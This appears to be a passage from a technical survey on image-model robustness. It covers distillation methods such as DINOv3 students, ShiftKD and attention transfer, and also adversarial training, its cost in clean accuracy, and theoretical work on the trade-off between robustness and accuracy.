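DeiT, a well-known image model, helped make distillation popular. It adds an extra token to the transformer, beside the class token, and trains that token's output on the predictions of a convolutional teacher. But a convolutional teacher does not necessarily make a transformer more robust. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, DeiT-S made slightly more errors on corrupted images when it had a ResNet-50 as its teacher.

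Noisy Student, a Google method, trains a student that is at least as large as its teacher. The teacher labels a huge collection of unlabelled images, and the student trains on them with augmentation and dropout, which make its task harder. The student can then serve as the next teacher. Google trained EfficientNet-L2 this way, and the extra JFT images, the augmentation and the teacher's labels could all have contributed to its position above the ImageNetV2 baseline.

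### DINOv3 and its students

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT with 7 billion parameters on images without labels or captions. To make it practical to use, they distilled it into ViTs of three standard sizes (Small, Base and Large) and several ConvNeXts. The Large ViT has about 300 million parameters, less than a twentieth of the teacher's, and they report that it comes close to the teacher on a variety of tasks.

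The teacher itself is unusually robust. The table covers classifiers trained on ImageNet on top of frozen networks. It gives their accuracies in percent, except in the last column, which gives errors. SigLIP 2 learned from images with captions, while the DINO models learned from images alone.

| Frozen network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C error |
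|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| Web-DINO, 7 billion parameters | 85.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 31.2 |
| DINOv2, ViT-g | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5, ViT-g | 88.0 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 67.1 | 81.3 | 68.4 | 27.1 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-g | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |

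DINOv3 is only 1.1 points more accurate than DINOv2 on ImageNet, but 10.0 points more accurate on renditions and 12.6 on ObjectNet. Size alone does not explain these gains, because Web-DINO is as large as DINOv3 and also learned without labels, yet it scored 15.5 points lower on renditions. Web-DINO trained on uncurated images, whereas DINOv3 trained on a large, automatically selected collection mixed with some of ImageNet. Their training methods also differ, so the data are only one likely cause of the gap.

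The students' robustness is harder to interpret. Suppose a ConvNeXt distilled from DINOv3 recognizes more renditions than the same ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet-21k's labels. The advantage could come from distillation itself or from the teacher's training images, which were different from ImageNet-21k's and far more numerous. If those images include many drawings, the data may explain the advantage, as it largely did for CLIP. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train the same ConvNeXt on the teacher's images without the teacher, and distill another from the teacher using only ImageNet-21k's images.

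Marrie and colleagues cite several experiments that come closer to such a control, including DINOv2's. In these, small models pretrained directly on large datasets did worse than small models distilled from a large model. This suggests that a teacher adds something beyond access to more images. However, the finding is about general performance, and a student can improve overall without gaining effective robustness.

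The table includes both AM-RADIO, a distilled model, and one of its teachers, DINOv2. AM-RADIO also learned from CLIP and a segmentation model called SAM. It is the same size as DINOv2 and beat it by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.7 points on renditions, but its error on corrupted images was 3.0 points higher. Combining several teachers therefore improved one kind of robustness and weakened another. The other teachers' scores would help show where each change came from.

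Many users need a small model for one particular task. Marrie and colleagues tested how best to prepare a large teacher for training such a model, mainly with DINOv2 models. Training only an output layer on the frozen teacher generally produced better students than fine-tuning the whole teacher, and took less compute. They suggest that fine-tuning can damage what the teacher learned in pretraining, which fits Kumar and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning can distort pretrained features.

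The teacher could also be much larger than the student. A ViT-S learned equally well from DINOv2's ViT-g and from the smaller ViT-L. In some cases the fine-tuned ViT-S was already more accurate than its teacher, and distillation still improved it.

Distillation can use images that have no correct label, because the teacher supplies the target. Marrie and colleagues had an image generator blend random pairs of training images, regardless of class. Using the blends only in the distillation part of the loss improved the students, but using them with labels as well lowered accuracy. All of these results measure the student's performance on its task, not how much of DINOv2's robustness it keeps.

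### Sixteen distillation methods under shift

*ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether distillation helps under distribution shift. The benchmark covers more than 30 methods, including 16 distillation algorithms, and most of the others augment or reduce the training data. The main experiment distilled a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet into a ResNet-18.

Three of the five datasets change the style or source of the pictures. In PACS, for example, a model trains on some of the four styles (art, cartoons, photographs and sketches) and is tested on another. The other two datasets contain a misleading cue. In CelebA-Blond, hair colour correlates with gender in the training pictures but not in the test pictures. ColorMNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour usually matches the class in training but usually contradicts it in testing. The table shows accuracy in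 percent for some of the methods.

| Model | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | CelebA-Blond | ColorMNIST | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, ResNet-50 | 82.6 | 70.7 | 38.8 | 84.7 | 11.9 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-18 without a teacher | 76.0 | 63.5 | 34.4 | 83.9 | 11.0 | 53.8 |
| Copying outputs | 81.1 | 65.4 | 37.5 | 84.6 | 12.9 | 56.3 |
| Copying features (FitNet) | 73.2 | 60.5 | 23.9 | 85.8 | 11.7 | 51.0 |
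| Copying activation maps (AT) | 80.7 | 65.5 | 37.4 | 84.6 | 10.7 | 55.8 |
| Copying outputs at several levels (LogitKD) | 80.6 | 66.0 | 39.4 | 84.4 | 11.1 | 56.3 |

Simply training the student to copy the teacher's outputs raised the average by 2.5 points. Two of the 15 more complicated algorithms matched this gain, and the rest did worse. Most of the gain came from the datasets in which the style or source of the images changes. On PACS, the student closed 5.1 points of the 6.6-point gap between a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher and the teacher itself.

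ColorMNIST has two classes, so guessing would score about 50%. Every model scored between 10% and 13%. Colour indicates the wrong class in about 90% of the test images, so a model relying almost entirely on colour would score in this range. The ResNet-18 trained without a teacher had learned the same cue from the data, so the teacher did not cause the problem, but it did not correct it either. Pretraining had the same limit in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments.

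The student's accuracy depends heavily on which of the teacher's features it copies. Zhang and colleagues matched the student's features to the teacher's at one of four depths. On PACS, matching at the last depth gave 82.1% accuracy, a point above copying only the teacher's outputs, while matching at any of the first three gave between 71.7% and 75.7%. Early features tend to record texture and other fine detail, which changes between photographs and sketches, while late features are more closely related to what the picture shows.

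The gain from distillation also depended on the student. Output copying improved a ResNet-18 by 5.1 points on PACS but a ResNet-34 by only 0.8, and it slightly lowered the accuracy of two very small networks. Pretraining mattered far more than the teacher. Even with distillation, a ResNet-18 that had not been pretrained on ImageNet reached only 38.2% on PACS.

A stronger teacher did not always produce a stronger student. A larger convolutional teacher scored 83.3% on PACS, slightly more than the ResNet-50 teacher, but its student scored 78.8%, compared with 81.1% for the ResNet-50's student. With a DeiT-S as the teacher, a small ConvNeXt averaged 68.7%, and its accuracy on sketches had a standard deviation of 27 points across runs. Because training was so unstable, this result is weak evidence about whether transformers can teach convolutional networks.

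Augmentation sometimes improved accuracy more than a better distillation algorithm did. With AutoAugment, which applies automatically chosen edits to the training images, the student reached 83.6% accuracy on PACS and outperformed its ResNet-50 teacher. Adding Gaussian noise to the images lowered the student's accuracy to 66.8%.

The benchmark measures accuracy under distribution shift rather than effective robustness, so some of the students' gains may come from better general accuracy. It also uses none of the ImageNet test sets that most of the other comparisons rely on.

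### Copying only the attention maps

In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) transferred only the teacher's attention patterns to the student, to find out which part of a teacher's knowledge brings robustness. The teacher and student were the same size, so this was not model compression. The teacher was a ViT-L pretrained as a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to reconstruct hidden patches of an image. The student started from random weights and learned to classify ImageNet.

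In the first method tested, attention copy, the student uses the teacher's attention maps directly and learns everything else, so both networks have to run for every image. In the second, attention distillation, the student computes its own maps and the loss pushes them towards the teacher's, so the teacher is no longer needed after training. All figures in the table are accuracies in percent.

| ViT-L | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
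|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 83.0 | 72.4 | 51.9 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Attention copy | 85.1 | 75.5 | 57.5 | 43.1 | 48.9 |
| Attention distillation | 85.7 | 75.9 | 56.8 | 42.9 | 54.3 |
| Fine-tuning all the teacher's weights | 85.7 | 76.4 | 59.6 | 45.2 | 56.5 |

On clean images, attention distillation matched fine-tuning, although the student never received the teacher's features. The student's features differed from the fine-tuned model's about as much as those of a network trained from scratch did. Attention from an untrained teacher lowered accuracy to 76.3%, so the benefit came from the attention patterns the teacher had learned, not from the constraint of matching attention maps.

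The fine-tuned model was more accurate than the attention student on all four distribution-shift test sets, by 0.5 points on ImageNetV2 and 2.2 to 2.8 points on the others. Because the two models have the same clean accuracy, these gaps are differences in effective robustness. Li and colleagues conclude that attention maps do not account for all the robustness of pretraining, and that the teacher's features also help. Still, the attention student achieved about four-fifths of fine-tuning's average gain over training from scratch.

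Attention maps were less useful when the teacher and student were trained on different datasets. With a teacher pretrained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, attention copy reached 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet, barely above training from scratch, while fine-tuning reached 85.2%. With an ImageNet teacher and a student trained to recognize plants and animals from the iNaturalist 2017 dataset, attention distillation reached 69.3% and fine-tuning 75.9%.

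### Training length and the robustness gap

An attention student has to learn its features from scratch, so it may take longer to become robust. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Jesse Ponnock tested this on 100 ImageNet classes, using a ViT-S student with a fourteenth of the ViT-L's parameters and about a tenth of its training data. The teacher was again an MAE of the student's size.

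Each method had three runs. A run stopped early if clean accuracy did not improve by at least 0.1 points in 25 epochs. This rule ended the three attention-distillation runs at very different times, so Ponnock repeated them with the same random seeds for the full 300 epochs. The gaps in the table show how much more of its clean accuracy the fine-tuned model retained on average across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

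| Run | Epoch of early stop | Clean accuracy, fine-tuned (%) | Clean accuracy, student at early stop (%) | Clean accuracy, student after 300 epochs (%) | Gap at early stop (points) | Gap after 300 epochs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 89.2 | 82.5 | 88.5 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 220 | 89.0 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 290 | 89.3 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The gap nearly disappeared in the first two runs and was no longer distinguishable from zero with the limited number of test images. In the third run, which had only ten epochs left, it shrank to just above the 1-point threshold Ponnock had set in advance. The attention maps hardly changed during the extra training, so better copying cannot explain the gain.

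Ponnock concludes that robustness develops later than accuracy, and that stopping rules based on clean accuracy end training too soon. The claim about stopping rules is well supported, since the first run gained both robustness and 6.0 points of clean accuracy when training continued past the point where the rule had stopped it. The claim that robustness develops later depends on the measure, because the retained share tends to rise with clean accuracy. At the early stop, the students were up to 6.7 points less accurate on clean images than the fine-tuned models, and this difference alone could produce a gap in the retained share.

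An appendix repeats the analysis using the usual definition of effective robustness, which is measured relative to a fitted baseline. Two of the three early gaps then change sign, making the attention students look more robust than the fine-tuned models. Across 15 attention-distillation runs, the correlation between training length and robustness changes from 0.98 to between −0.56 and −0.85, depending on which models the baseline includes. The models' clean accuracies range only from 82.5% to 89.3%, which is too narrow for a reliable baseline, so this analysis is also inconclusive.

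The comparison after 300 epochs is safer because the clean accuracies are then within 1.1 points of each other. Comparing saved versions of the models at nearly equal clean accuracy, around 88%, gave similar results, with gaps of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.5 points.

These small averages combine test sets with different results. After full training, the fine-tuned models retained 2.5 to 3.8 points more on ImageNet-A in every run, while the attention students retained slightly more on ImageNet-R. Both comparisons are rough because ImageNet-A covers only 15 of the 100 classes and ImageNet-R only 19.

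The ViT-L result still stands because the models compared had equal clean accuracy, so it does not depend on the definition of effective robustness. But Li and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs, and Ponnock predicts that longer training would narrow their gap too. Testing this would only require training the same student for longer, though that would be expensive for a model of this size.

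The models ranked differently on ImageNet-C. The fine-tuned model retained 75.5% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images, a model trained from scratch retained 72.2%, and the fully trained attention students retained only 70.7% to 71.2%. But the students had higher clean accuracy than the model trained from scratch, so they still classified slightly more corrupted images correctly (about 62% to 63% compared with 61%, calculated by multiplying the retained share by clean accuracy). The test included only one fine-tuned model and one model trained from scratch.

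### Changing the attention on purpose

By KL divergence, the attention students' maps were 97 times closer to the teacher's than the fine-tuned model's maps were, even though the fine-tuned model had started with the teacher's weights. Copying the maps so closely did not prevent the early gap, and the maps might even have caused it if they suit reconstructing images better than classifying them.

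Ponnock tested one version of this idea by changing the attention maps directly. Different patches in an image may all attend to the same few places, so Ponnock added a penalty for this redundancy and tried it at four strengths. The strongest penalty reduced redundancy by about half the difference between the attention students and the fine-tuned models, while clean accuracy after full training stayed about the same.

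The experiment found no clear effect on robustness. At matched clean accuracy, the average change in the retained share was less than 1 point at every strength, with no consistent direction. The three runs at each strength varied so much that an effect of a few points is still possible. The experiment also changed only one property of attention in one direction, making it less redundant, whereas the fine-tuned models have more redundant attention than the students.

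Ponnock considers the results consistent with the view that the missing robustness lies in the features. The results do not show this directly, because the experiment did not transfer or alter the features.

### Teachers whose attention does not transfer

Both attention studies used students with the same architecture as their teachers. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 families with a standard ViT as the student. Compared with training from scratch, seven families improved the student and four made it worse: CLIP, BEiTv2, DINOv2 and a version of DINOv2 with extra tokens called registers.

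For two families of each kind, they also tested ViT-S students on natural shifts after 100 epochs of attention distillation. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Teacher | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 35.9 | 22.1 | 9.2 |
| DeiT | 69.5 | 42.3 | 29.7 | 17.6 |
| DINO | 69.9 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 17.2 |
| DINOv2 | 61.4 | 32.8 | 19.5 | 6.0 |
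| DINOv2 with registers | 61.6 | 32.2 | 19.0 | 5.8 |

Attention maps from DINO and DeiT raised the student's accuracy on all four shifts, but maps from DINOv2 lowered it, even though DINOv2 is newer and generally stronger than DINO. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures changed in the same direction, so the table shows that students became better or worse overall and does not isolate a change in effective robustness.

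The cause was a mismatch between the architectures. DINOv2, for instance, rescales each block's output with learned factors, which the standard ViT lacks. When Qin and colleagues added each teacher's missing components to the student, randomly initialized, attention transfer helped for all four families. Without attention transfer, the same components made a student trained from scratch worse.

Another experiment also suggests that the rest of the network matters. Each transformer block also contains an MLP, a small network that processes every patch separately. A ViT-S initialized with random weights reached 65.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 63.7% when initialized with only DINOv2's attention weights and 69.2% with only DINOv2's MLP weights. A student can therefore benefit from a teacher's features even when it cannot use the teacher's attention. The test measured clean accuracy,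 not robustness, so it supports only part of the explanation that features carry the missing robustness.

### A teacher that sees clean pictures

In all these methods, teacher and student receive much the same images. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026) instead gave the teacher a clean image and the student a badly distorted copy, then trained the student to reproduce the teacher's features. Both models were ViT-B/16s initialized with the same DINO weights, so the aim was again robustness and not a smaller model.

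The loss combines all the kinds of copying except outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}=\big\|h_s^{\mathrm{cls}}-h_t^{\mathrm{cls}}\big\|^2+\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\big\|h_s^{p}-h_t^{p}\big\|^2+50\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attn}} .$$

The first term compares the class tokens, which describe the whole image. The second compares the P patch vectors, and the third compares how the class token distributes its attention over the patches in the last layer. The factor of 50 makes up for the small size of the attention term.

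After training the student for 25 epochs on ImageNet-100, Alexis and colleagues fine-tuned it on labeled distorted images. The baseline was the same DINO model fine-tuned on distorted images without those 25 epochs. An earlier method, contrastive inversion, also pairs clean and distorted images but uses a CLIP ResNet-101. The table lists percent accuracy on distorted test images.

| Distortion | Fine-tuning only | Distilling the class token only | Full distillation | Contrastive inversion |
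|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of pixels removed | 78.3 | 81.2 | 81.9 | 83.9 |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 82.6 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 77.5 |
| Strong Gaussian blur | 80.1 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 78.7 |

Full distillation improved on fine-tuning by 2.1 to 3.9 points, and the class token alone provided 72% to 90% of that gain. Adding the attention term to the class token changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points in either direction. Contrastive inversion was better when most pixels were missing but clearly worse under noise and blur. Its architecture and pretraining also differ, so it is hard to say why.

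The benefit was larger on some other datasets. With 90% of the pixels removed, distillation raised accuracy from 69.5% to 91.0% on STL-10, a ten-class set of ordinary photographs, and from 56.2% to 76.0% on the Camelyon17 tissue images. On blurred images, distillation added only 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 points on RESISC45, a set of aerial images.

Some of the distilled student's advantage could come from extra training, since it had already trained on distorted images for 25 epochs before fine-tuning. A fairer baseline would train the ordinary model on the same images for the same number of epochs, without a clean teacher.

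The result also concerns a narrower kind of robustness than ImageNet-C is meant to measure. Alexis and colleagues trained a separate encoder for each type of distortion and tested it on that type. The encoders kept their advantage over ordinary fine-tuning when the distortion was stronger than in training, but a camera that produces noisy images one day and blurry ones the next would need a model that handles both.

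## Adversarial training and its cost in clean accuracy

The distilled students above learned to handle noise and blur, which do not depend on the model, but an attacker looks for the change that most harms one particular model. Adversarial training is the most successful defence so far, but it usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. On ImageNet, the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models is on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same architectures trained normally.

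Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training must reduce clean accuracy. The reduction is provably unavoidable for some kinds of data, but nobody has shown that this applies to photographs. On CIFAR-10, the best models of recent years are more accurate than the best models of 2018 on both clean and attacked images.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

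$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big].$$

Here 𝓛 is the loss, δ is the change to the pixels, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one colour value. The inner maximum represents the attacker, and the outer minimum represents the defender.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves every colour value by a small amount a in the direction that raises the loss, then cuts back any change that exceeds the limit:

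$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+a\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L})\big).$$

After a few such steps, training updates the model's weights on the altered image. The search has to start again for every batch because the weights have changed, so adversarial training takes several times as much compute as ordinary training.

TRADES, a popular variant, uses separate loss terms for clean accuracy and robustness. It minimizes the ordinary loss on the clean image plus λ times a penalty, which measures how far an attacker can move the model's class probabilities from those for the clean image. A larger λ increases robustness but often lowers clean accuracy.

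The limit ε has a similar effect. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) trained five copies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, changing only the ε used in training. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Limit in training | Clean | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
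| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

Adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by 2 points and raised accuracy under attacks of the same size by 29 points. Raising the limit from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by another 4.4 points and helped only against the strongest attack. A model trained for strong attacks is therefore a poor choice if only weak ones are likely.

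Hou and Liu also built a single network that takes the expected limit as an extra input and adjusts its internal signals to match. On CIFAR-10, it reached 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% at 8/255. These scores come from different settings of the network, so a user who cannot tell whether an image has been attacked still faces the trade-off. The method did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, where its larger version scored 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a network trained for that limit.

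### The cost across 186 published models

Papers on adversarial training often report a robust model's clean accuracy without saying what the same network would have reached under normal training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated the gap between these two accuracies for the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. The table shows average gaps in percentage points. The ℓ₂ limit applies to the overall size of the change to an image (the square root of the summed squared changes in colour values), not to each colour value separately.

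| Dataset and limit | Models | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Gap to same architecture | Gap to best normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −8.5 | −17.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −7.6 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ limit of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −3.5 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −17.5 | −29.5 |

The 8.5-point gap on ImageNet is probably an underestimate. Bunzel took the accuracies of the normally trained models from torchvision's older weights, which come from the original training recipes. Torchvision's newer recipe gave Gavrikov and Keuper's ResNet-50 about four more points, so using the newer weights could alone widen the gap by that much for this architecture. The change would probably be smaller for ConvNeXt and Swin, whose original recipes were already modern.

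The 17.9-point gap overstates how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because much of it could come from data and model size. The best normal model, CoCa, is a large model trained on images with text and reaches 91.0%, whereas 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no extra data. Bunzel also gives a comparison without extra data, but its best model has the same 91.0%, so it seems to still include CoCa.

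On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, many of the architecture matches are only approximate, because nobody has published the accuracy of the exact network under normal training. Counting only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points but leaves just ten models. Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, which is impossible if the average is 87.5%. The averages in the tables are consistent with one another.

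### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where a robust model has to be less accurate. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one reliable feature and d weak features. The reliable feature x₁ equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

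With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will rely on this average because x₁ alone is right only 95% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06 can shift each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, which moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The accuracy of the classifier that was right 99.9% of the time falls to 0.1%. The same shift reduces the magnitude of x₁ from 1 to 0.94 at worst, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its 95% accuracy.

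Combining the features differently does not avoid the problem. Among 100 clean examples, about five have a misleading x₁, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most one of these five wrong. Shifting the weak features of an ordinary class +1 example leaves it with x₁ = +1 and weak features typical of class −1, so it looks exactly like a clean class −1 example with a misleading x₁. The classifier labels at least four in five such examples −1, so it is right on at most one in five of the attacked ones. Ordinary examples make up 95% of the data, so accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

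In general, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta ,$$

which is 19δ when p = 0.95.

| Clean accuracy (%) | Highest possible accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| 99 | 19 |
| 98 | 38 |
| 96 | 76 |
| 95 | 95 |

More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues think something similar happens with photographs. In their view, ordinary networks gain accuracy from many faint patterns that an attacker can reverse, and adversarial training stops networks from using those patterns.

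In their experiments, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With the full datasets, it lowered clean accuracy. The theory predicts this result if faint patterns become useful only once a model has enough data to learn them, although other explanations would also fit.

People seem to be a counterexample, because they recognize objects accurately and hardly notice these attacks. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use cues that people ignore.

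### Are image classes far enough apart?

The construction depends on the classes overlapping, so that a small change can turn an example of one class into a rare but otherwise typical example of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images overlap in this way. For every image, they found the nearest image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any one colour value on a scale from 0 to 1.

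| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes in training data | Smallest distance from a test image to another class | Usual attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

All the distances are more than twice the attack limit. To get them, Yang and colleagues had to exclude a few images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes). Most of these images were duplicates with conflicting labels.

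If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is always right and that no change smaller than r can fool. It measures the distance from an image to each class and picks the nearest class. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat lies 0.212 from the nearest dog. An attack of 0.031 leaves it at most 0.031 from the cats and at least 0.181 from the dogs, so the classifier still picks "cat". Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in these tasks and comes from current training methods.

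But this classifier needs to know every image that could belong to each class, including those outside the training set. Large distances are also a poor measure of how hard the task is, because two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel. If someone shuffled a dataset's labels at random, the classes would still be far apart, near-duplicates aside, but no model could learn to classify new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues more generally that even if a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, the robust one may not be learnable from the available data.

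Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. An adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and 83.5% of clean test images. Under attack, its accuracy was 93.5% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. The network was nearly robust on the training images, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones.

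Adding dropout, which discourages memorization, to TRADES on SVHN raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Dropout also helped ordinary training, which reached 96.7% on clean images, so the gap in clean accuracy narrowed only from 4.0 points to 2.6. On CIFAR-10, the model with the highest accuracy under attack, 52.3%, had a clean accuracy of 84.7%, which was still nine points below that of ordinary training. Since dropout improved both scores at once, the earlier models cannot have been at a fundamental limit.

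### How many examples does robustness need?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a robust classifier can need far more training examples than an accurate one. Their main model has two clouds of points with d features, centred at θ and −θ with spread σ. Miller and colleagues used a similar model to explain the linear trend.

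A linear classifier shows why. It computes a score w·x, and an attacker who can change each feature by ε can lower the correct class's score by exactly

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| .$$

Noise in a model's weights increases the total effect an attacker can have on its output. On clean images, random errors in thousands of weights mostly cancel out, but an attacker who knows the weights can push every feature in the harmful direction, so the errors add up.

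Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. The learner multiplies a single training example by its label and uses the result as the weights. A new image of the correct class has an average score of about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so clean accuracy exceeds 99.9%. The absolute weights sum to about 40,700, so an attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the score by about 10,200, and accuracy drops to roughly 50%. If the learner averages four examples instead, the noise in each weight halves. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400, and accuracy under attack rises above 99%.

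Schmidt and colleagues proved that when one example is enough for clean accuracy, robustness requires on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of features and ε is the size of the perturbation. This lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, so a better training method cannot avoid it.

Under this argument, a model can be both accurate and robust once it has enough data, which is impossible in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues. The argument also fits the CIFAR-10 results. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that had about 87% clean accuracy but only 47% under attack, roughly 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was around 90%. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, so a network can undo small changes by rounding each pixel, and adding this step greatly reduced the number of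 examples needed.

A shortage of data explains poor robustness, and it may also help explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) studied a curve-fitting problem in which the true curve is a staircase. A model that must also fit the altered points can learn a more complicated curve, which is inaccurate where there are no training points. The gap in clean error between robust and ordinary models shrank as the training set grew.

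This seems to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when data was scarce but hurt it as data increased. Both findings could be right if the gap first opens as ordinary models learn to use faint patterns, then narrows once robust models also have enough examples. Finding out which happens with photographs would require much larger training sets.

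The staircase result suggests a remedy that needs no extra labels. An ordinary model, which is accurate on clean images, labels a large unlabelled collection, and the robust model trains on these images too. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) proved that this method, robust self-training, removes the trade-off entirely for linear regression. On CIFAR-10, with extra images from the Tiny Images collection, it had lower error than plain adversarial training, both on clean images and under attack, for every size of labelled training set. This is good evidence that some of the loss of clean accuracy comes from too little data, but without a comparison to an ordinary model, it doesn't show that the loss would vanish.

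### Larger models and better architectures

Schmidt and colleagues reported 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, the best published result in 2018. The top model in Bunzel's 2026 copy of RobustBench reaches 75.3% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images, and its clean accuracy is about six points above the 2018 model's. A designer with a fixed network and dataset still has to trade clean accuracy against robustness, but the best available combination of the two has improved greatly.

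| Leaderboard | Leading network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ limit of 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.1 | 44.8 |

All four models use MeanSparse, a method that adjusts a robust network after training. A WideResNet is a ResNet with more channels, and the two numbers in its name give its depth and how much wider it is. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better models may exist.

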